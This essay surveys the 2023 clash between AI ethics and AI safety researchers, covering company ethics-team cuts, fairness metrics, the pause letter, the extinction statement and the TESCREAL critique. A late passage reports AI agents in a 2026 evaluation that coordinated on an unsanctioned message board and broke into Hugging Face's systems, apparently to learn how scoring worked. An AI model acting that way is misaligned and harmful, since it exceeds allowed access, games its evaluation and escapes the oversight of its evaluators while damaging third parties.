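# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2023: present harms versus extinction risk

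## The AI ethics field in 2023 and the cuts to company ethics teams

In 2023 two communities that study the dangers of artificial intelligence argued in public over which dangers should come first. The AI ethics community does research and advocacy on discrimination, labour, surveillance, accountability and power in AI systems already in use. Its members use the term "present harms" for the damage these systems do now, such as wrongful arrests and the exploitation of workers who label training data. The AI safety community works mainly on the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI or misuse it catastrophically.

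Much of the safety community's concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Some members of the community are also longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists consider human extinction worse than the deaths it involves because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Many people worry about AI catastrophe without being longtermists.

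Five women were among the best-known figures in AI ethics at the start of 2023. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had published *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face-analysis programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji worked with Buolamwini on follow-up audits and became a leading advocate of outside auditing. Gebru co-wrote a paper usually called "Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, with whom she had led Google's ethical AI team. It warned that large language models absorb the prejudices of their training text and produce fluent language without understanding it.

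That paper led to Gebru's departure from Google. In November 2020 managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru replied with conditions, and in early December the company treated this as a resignation; she says Google fired her. A Google executive wrote that she had not followed the company's rules for publishing research, but other employees said Google did not generally enforce those rules, according to a Washington Post article of 30 March 2023 that Prasashan reposted. Google dismissed Mitchell two months after Gebru left, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. Mitchell later joined the start-up Hugging Face. Gebru founded a research institute outside the industry and told the Post that she had come to see companies' internal ethics work as "window dressing". Many in the field reached a similar conclusion, which affected how they interpreted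 the layoffs that followed.

### What fairness research measures

Algorithmic fairness, the technical core of the field, is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally, and of how to measure and correct unequal treatment. "Equally" has several reasonable meanings, and they can conflict. Suppose a court uses a risk score to predict which defendants will reoffend, and applies it to two groups of 100 people.

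| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Everyone the score flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Non-reoffenders the score flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The score is even-handed by two measures. It flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

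Better programming of the same kind of score would not remove the gap, because it follows from the arithmetic. Write *p* for a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = (share of reoffenders found) × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Precision here is the share of flagged people who reoffend. With both percentages at 80%, the product of the terms before the last is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The last term is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the results are 20% and 5%. If the base rates differ and the score makes mistakes, at least one of the three measures must also differ between the groups.

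A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but other measures of accuracy would get worse. Lowering the first group's rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would mean finding only 20% of that group's reoffenders instead of 80%. Raising the second group's rate to 20% would mean wrongly flagging 16 people in that group, so only half of its flags would be correct.

Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found in 2016 that the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims were correct, but they relied on different measures. The base rate is also open to question, because reoffending is usually measured by arrests,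 and police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. Facial recognition software had matched video footage to an old photograph of her, and the victim had then picked her out of a photo line-up. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. Kashmir Hill, who reported the arrest in the New York Times that August, counted Woodruff as the sixth person known to have reported being falsely accused after a facial recognition match. All six were Black. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that software produced the lead.

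### The end of Microsoft's ethics and society team

Large technology companies had hired people to catch such problems before release. In March 2023, news came out that Microsoft had abolished one of its main teams for this work. The pause letter, an open letter asking for a halt to the training of more powerful models, appeared the same month. The fullest account of the Microsoft cut is Platformer's newsletter report *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting.

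Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles. The team's job was to turn them into product decisions and, as one former employee put it, to "create rules in areas where there were none". It designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which product designers imagine how a system might hurt people. By 2022 it was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into its whole range of software.

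As part of that work, the team wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which generates images from written prompts. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team warned that this could harm artists and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It proposed blocking the names of living artists as prompts and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

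In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven. In the meeting that Platformer heard, John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, said that pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high", so much of the team would move elsewhere. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern with Microsoft's effects on society. "I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, but he said the team was "evolving" rather than "going away". On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

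Microsoft responded through a spokesperson, who told CNN that it had "hundreds of people working on these issues across the company", some of them in new teams that had grown since 2017, as Duffy reported in *'It's an especially bad time'*. The company also said that the cut had eliminated fewer than ten jobs. Both statements may well be true, but the figure of hundreds came without a breakdown, so it is hard to tell how many of those people did the work full-time or could delay a release.

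### The other companies

Twitter had made its cuts first. Its machine learning ethics team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, had 18 people. It had corrected an image-cropping algorithm that appeared to favour white faces, and had offered prizes to outsiders who could show bias in Twitter's systems. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and within days laid off Chowdhury and all but one of the team. According to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, the members had expected the layoffs and hurried to release months of research in the preceding weeks. Twitter did not answer reporters' questions.

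Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, set up a responsible AI team in 2022 to look for discrimination in how it recommended streamers. In March 2023 it laid off that team, a handful of people, along with about 400 of its 2,500 employees. The company declined to discuss the team and pointed to a post by its chief executive on the economic climate.

Meta's case is easy to muddle, because it had two teams with similar names.

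- Responsible Innovation, founded in 2018, had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for potential harms in new products. Meta disbanded it in September 2022. The company said that it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most members, though it did not guarantee all of them a job, as Taylor reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022).
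- Responsible AI worked on harms from Meta's AI technology itself. In March 2023 its director told Fortune that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". That November the company broke the team up and sent most of its staff to the group building generative AI products, Reuters reported, citing The Information. The rest went to AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson said the change would help the company scale its safety work, according to Verdict.

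Google disputed a Financial Times report that it had laid off some ethics staff among more than 12,000 job cuts at its parent company, Alphabet. "These claims are inaccurate," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that Google was still investing in its responsible AI teams. The Financial Times relied on one person close to the company, and Google would not tell the newspaper how many ethics jobs had been cut, so it remains unclear whether Google cut ethics staff.

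The cuts to ethics staff were small everywhere. The same Financial Times article, *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, which survives in a repost by Creatori di Futuro, put the total number of ethics staff cut "in the dozens", among tens of thousands of layoffs across the industry. A general downturn explains some of the cuts, but in Montgomery's account the reason was speed.

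### Whether the work moved or lost its force

The companies' position was that ethics work had matured and now belonged inside product teams. Some outsiders saw merit in this. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethicists and engineers would benefit from understanding each other's goals and constraints, though he also wanted a separate layer of oversight. Even Chowdhury, whom Musk had just laid off, saw possible benefits if companies were serious about it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, was more doubtful. She had seen Microsoft spread ethical principles through the organisation, but she told Meyer, for *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), that the arrangement was probably not stable without a central team.

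Critics argue that ethicists lost their power to object. An ethicist inside a product team reports to the manager whose launch is at stake, whereas a central team can oppose the launch without defying its own boss. There is one good piece of evidence from the time on how much central teams could do with that freedom.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), presented at FAccT, a main conference of the field, draws on interviews with 25 people. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews are good evidence of how such jobs can go wrong, but the sample is too small and self-selected to show reliably how often they do. The companies are anonymous,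 so readers cannot match an interview to a particular layoff.

Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly. What they lacked was authority, and Ali and colleagues traced this to three features of the companies:

- Launch dates came first. Product teams often called in the ethics staff after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Interviewees reported better results when they joined at the design stage.
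- Companies rewarded what they could count. One intern had to show that a safeguard would save more money than it cost, and never saw anyone manage it. Engineers who received fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.
- Constant reorganisation broke up the relationships on which the staff relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

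Ethics staff relied on persuasion. One staff member very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make "a better product". Raising a serious objection was personally risky. Interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, and many named Gebru as the example. Another interviewee, who had started his company's ethics work, quit because he expected to become a whistle-blower without protection.

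These findings count against both readings, though they support the companies' claim that early contact with product teams works better than a late review. But an ethicist who moves into a product team comes under the same deadlines and metrics that made the work hard before. The critics probably overrate what the companies abolished, since most of these teams could only advise and complain. Members of Microsoft's team, for example, said they could not get two modest safeguards into an image generator.

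At Microsoft and Meta, most of the ethics staff moved to other teams, but they lost the ability to object as a group. At Twitter, almost nobody was left to move. At Twitch, a person familiar with the change told the Financial Times that every team building AI products had become responsible for bias, but a former member of the ethics team told the Post that colleagues who had worked on it part-time now had other subjects. It is hard to check whether every team takes responsibility for bias, and the evidence that they do at Twitch looks weak.

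Dedicated ethics jobs have not recovered since. In The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025), a British consultant described work in her field declining. OpenAI's head of ethics, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in July 2026, and the company had no plans to replace her directly, according to Ramesh's *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (2026). OpenAI said, much as Microsoft had, that many teams worked on ethics. Safety teams have also been cut. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026).

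## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the case for each priority

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in the same month as the Microsoft cut. The letter is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. Its signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree to pause quickly.

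Other AI research could continue during the pause, while companies and independent experts wrote shared safety rules for advanced systems and outside auditors checked that developers followed them. The letter also listed permanent measures, including specialised regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

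In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell raised the practical objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. The institute did not propose a number.

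### The Stochastic Parrots citation and the reply

The letter opened with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote cited twelve works in support, including *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines that escape human control, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). *Stochastic Parrots* covered different dangers, including biased training text and the environmental and financial cost of ever larger language models. It also recommended looking for research directions other than ever larger models, which is close to what the letter called for.

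Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing researchers "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that standard the citation was a mistake, because the cited researchers believed that AI posed profound risks but not that it had human-competitive intelligence.

They said so on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their reply on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, the paper's other authors, also signed it. They listed three kinds of harm already under way:

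- Companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, for products that enriched a few firms.
- Synthetic media were spreading, which reproduced oppression and endangered the supply of reliable information.
- Power was collecting in a few hands, which made social inequality worse.

They complained that the letter dealt with none of this, which is nearly right. The letter does object to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and it raises propaganda and lost jobs as questions about the future, but it contains nothing on discrimination or on the people who label data. Future of Life Institute staff filled some of the gap the same day by naming discrimination, economic concentration and damage to labour as harms that "merit work to solve".

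The two groups agreed on more than their tone suggested. Gebru and colleagues supported watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such recommendations. Gebru and colleagues also agreed that technology leaders should not make decisions about AI alone, though they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley making them either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, and artists whose work companies had taken.

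They asked for regulation to make companies transparent and accountable, instead of a pause. Companies would have to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and accept liability for what their systems generate. A legislator could support all of this without any view on whether AI will exceed human abilities. The authors also objected to the longtermist ideas they saw behind the letter.

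### The extinction statement and the case for it

No pause had begun by 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in California, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the most prominent signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

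The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave no probability, date or particular policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. According to its preamble, experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to publicise how many shared that concern.

Bengio set out the reasoning behind his signature in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written in June 2023 as a dialogue with a sceptic. He argued that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is so large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to an average of 80 million deaths. This calculation doesn't depend on longtermism, because it counts only people who are alive now.

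Bengio also suggested a way to estimate the risk. He asked readers to put probabilities on four claims, assuming that governments make no relevant new rules:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
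- **D:** Even if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle term is the chance that B or C happens, treating the two as independent. It may well be close to 1, since B takes only one malicious person anywhere. A reader who gives A a 50% chance and is 90% confident in the defences would then get 0.5 × 1 × 0.1, or 5%. Bengio acknowledged that the inputs are guesses. The catastrophes he counts also include severe damage to democracy and human rights, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower than the result.

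The signatories' other main argument was that superhuman AI might arrive soon and governments are slow to act. Bengio had once expected it in 20 to 100 years, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4, his 95% confidence interval was 5 to 20 years. He noted that people had proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s, without knowing what form the technology would take. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, made the same point about pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19.

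Neither of them accepted that this work had to take attention away from addressing present harms. Bengio compared that to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. Audits, oversight and tests for harm would help with both present harms and extinction risk, and he thought the publicity about extinction was speeding up regulation in general. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety backed several proposals from AI ethics groups, including one to make developers legally liable for harm and another to let people override automated decisions.

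### The objections from AI ethics

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, thought the risk too speculative to rank this way. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she called it misleading to put extinction from AI on a level with climate change and pandemics, which already affect millions of people. The statement mentions nuclear war, however, not climate change. Governments take nuclear war seriously although a full-scale one has never happened, so a risk cannot be dismissed just because it is hypothetical. Luccioni's objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because people have seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas in 2023 the case for AI extinction consisted almost entirely of argument. Bengio answered that "uncertain" is different from "unlikely", and that the right response to a plausible but vague danger is to study it.

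Bender suspected a "media stunt" and told Vice that the statement made the companies' technology look "way more powerful and effective than it is". Luccioni thought it suited firms like OpenAI to have the public worry about extinction instead of data consent and the legality of their systems. Some circumstantial evidence supported this. The week before, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its AI Act, which would have required summaries of copyrighted training data. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and makes nations compete to build one.

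The suspicion fits some signatories much better than others. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that most signatories, including themselves, were academics outside industry. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

Gebru's complaint was about responsibility. She said that suggesting language models might one day think for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans ...". Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, quotes her reply to an imagined developer who blames the super-powerful tool, "Well, no—it's you that's the problem." This objection would still apply if AI became extremely capable, because somebody would still have chosen to build and release it. It applies to the pause letter's description of "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control, but not to the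 letter's proposals, which included liability.

The best-known objection is the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, developed the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023. They wrote about wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Their example of distraction was the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer. Bender and Hanna called the commitments toothless and thought they hinted at an apocalypse when they should have addressed real harms.

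The distraction argument assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and that present harms deserve the attention more. The first assumption is an empirical claim, which researchers later tested in experiments. The second depends on how large the extinction risk is. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore suggests that the two sides would stop arguing about distraction if they agreed about the risks. That seems right to me for the second assumption.

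### Misuse first, or both at once

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, rejected the priority the statement gave to extinction risk. They granted that the progress of 2023 might have made a rogue AI system more likely, but argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do anything such a system could, and much sooner. They also expected the people who control the technology to use it to gather wealth and power, and thought the rules industry leaders were proposing would help them do so.

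They argued that the signatories faced a dilemma. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is distant and depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, more urgent risks should come first. Bengio's view fell between the two. He thought superhuman AI was perhaps 5 to 20 years away and that governments would need much of that time to prepare. The dilemma is harder for the executives to answer, because they kept building AI systems after signing the statement.

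Part of this disagreement is about labels. Lazar and colleagues feared some of the same events as Bengio, since deliberate misuse is claim B in his formula. They also wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones, which is close to what Bengio proposed.

That August, Brauner and Chan, who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures, published the fullest reply to the distraction argument. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. Their example was a program meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most, which measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the program underestimated their needs. The other cause is competition with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority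 automated its fraud checks for efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell into poverty. Brauner and Chan expected the same causes to do far more damage once AI systems ran important parts of the economy and the armed forces.

They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Audits are the best example of a shared remedy because they had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also reveal whether a system can copy itself. Monitoring large stocks of computing power would have done little to help the Dutch families, since a fraud-risk profile does not need a huge training run. Brauner and Chan conceded that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and a funder with a fixed budget would still have to choose between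 them.

### The charge of hype in late 2026

Many of the critics assumed that the technology was much weaker than the warnings implied. Bender and Hanna stated this in a form that later events could test when they wrote in Scientific American that language models do not understand text, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a stock answer to any question. OpenAI had reported that its models could solve problems absent from their training data, but Bender and Hanna objected that nobody could check this because the company kept the data secret.

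Unsolved problems in mathematics offer a way around the secrecy, since no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found. One such problem concerned matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Decades of human work had reduced the number of steps for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices to about *n* to the power 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about *n* to the power 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that on 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

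Models also improved quickly on unfamiliar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

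This refutes the Magic 8 Ball comparison. It is still debatable whether a model understands its own proof, but a system's danger depends on what it can do. The critics had a better case about the models of 2023. GPT-4 made many elementary mistakes, and the pause letter overstated the abilities of that year's systems when it described them as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

Bender has not changed her mind. In January 2026, she argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. In May she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, she urged regulators to look at "the real harms" to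 the environment, labour, education and health care (KIRO 7, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). "Unsubstantiated" is hard to defend after the results of that autumn, but her claims about harm do not depend on that word.

Whether extinction is likely is a separate question. In Bengio's formula, the new proofs mainly raise the probability of A, the claim that people will soon be able to build superhuman systems. They provide little evidence about whether such systems will become dangerous or whether defences against them will work.

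In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Small-scale loss of control is therefore no longer hypothetical, though it is still far from human extinction. Gebru might have feared that the agents' part in the attack would shield their maker, but it did not shield OpenAI from being sued. California filed a lawsuit in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*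 (2026).

### Which present harms have grown

Of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors listed in 2023, the concentration of power has the clearest trend. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Tom's Hardware put their 2026 total at $725 billion, 77% more (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Spending is only a rough measure of power, but very few organisations can spend that much.

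The evidence on jobs is mixed. Bender and Hanna warned that employers would use AI to lay people off from stable work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the whole explanation, because youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to it, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

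There is less evidence about data workers and artists. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) describes companies that still exploit data labellers in poorer countries and profit from creative work without a licence or payment. Both practices have clearly continued since 2023, but it is harder to say how much they have grown.

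## The TESCREAL critique, the Chicago conference and the distance between the two communities

When Gebru and her co-authors objected to longtermism in their reply to the pause letter, she was already working on a broader argument with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They wanted to explain why companies were trying to build AGI in the first place, and their answer was a group of seven overlapping ideologies. Naming all seven each time made their draft unmanageable, so Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

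- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will change the world faster than people can follow
- cosmism, in its modern form the hope that people will merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe
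- rationalism, a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning
- effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism

The argument reached the public in pieces. In January 2023 Torres (2023) opened *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series for the website Truthdig, with an article on Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. Gebru spoke about the dangers of AGI at Stanford on 15 February, as *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reported in The Stanford Daily, and Torres explained the acronym in a Twitter thread in March. In April Gebru gave a talk on eugenics and AGI at Middlebury College, which a student, Ellingwood (2023), wrote up in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures*.

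On 15 June, Torres went through the ideologies one by one in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). By then Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes slowing AI down, had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In July, Gebru and Torres discussed the idea at Truthdig's public event *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). The journal First Monday published their full paper in April 2024, more than a year after the Twitter thread.

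### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements back to eugenics. The first eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to "improve" the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave followed advances in genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, one of its early advocates, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or have close ties to it.

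Huxley's role is not in dispute, but the ancestry counts against anyone now only if the later movements also inherited what was wrong with eugenics, chiefly its ranking of human beings and its use of force. Torres has some evidence on ranking. In a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He later listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. Bostrom apologised for the email and repudiated it in January 2023, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

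Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain "widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Quotations from prominent people cannot show how common these attitudes are; that would take something like a survey. Transhumanists generally want individuals to choose their own enhancements, without coercion. Torres replies that such a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, but this is a prediction and needs its own argument.

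The critics also cite personal and financial ties. Bostrom belonged to several of the movements, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Torres's Truthdig article defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. This test is loose, because a person can have links to a movement without sharing its beliefs.

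These ties explain the pursuit of AGI only if the beliefs changed what the funders did. That is quite plausible for the early years. Gebru recalled at the Truthdig event that about ten years earlier the people pursuing such ideas were on the fringe, and many AI researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. Anyone who paid for an AGI company then needed an unusual reason. The beliefs are a less plausible explanation for what the largest companies do today. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers the ideologies just as important. However, expected profit is probably enough to explain why such firms now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

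Torres also argues that the movements share a hope for a post-human future, in which digital people live for as long as they like and spread through space. The numbers involved can overwhelm every other concern. Take Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible digital lives, and suppose there is only a 1% chance that it is right. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth:

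10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives

About 8 billion people are alive today. Torres fears that someone who acted on this arithmetic could justify neglecting or even harming them for a tiny gain in safety. The best evidence that anyone reasons this way comes from Yudkowsky, who had proposed an international ban on advanced AI, enforced by military strikes if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to reproduce, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

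In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan replied that hardly anyone lives by such calculations. People who reorganise their careers around AI risk generally expect powerful AI within decades, and do not rely on a one-in-a-billion chance. Longtermist philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved, and large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and future generations. Brennan added that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. This is a good answer to the claim that the movement bases its decisions on such arithmetic, though it does not explain away Yudkowsky's remark about the stars.

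The paper ends by recommending that engineers build systems for defined tasks and stop trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres think a system that is supposed to do anything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design tests to determine what it should and should not be used for. Unlike a general assistant, a tool for reading chest X-rays has a known patient population and a known range of errors.

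This is the best part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the rest. It needs only the premise that safety testing requires a limited set of uses, which people could accept even if they had never heard of Huxley or if they fear extinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 illustrate the problem, since they went beyond the task their evaluators had set. One objection to the recommendation is that developers can restrict and monitor a general system without first listing everything it might do, although that gives weaker assurance. Giving up general systems would also mean losing more now than in 2023, because they can do far more.

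### The objections

A belief can have an ugly origin and still be true. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, which fairness researchers use. Gebru and Torres evidently know this history, since *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list on DAIR's website, has included an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same kind of argument from origins against Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about end-times belief to twentieth-century theology.

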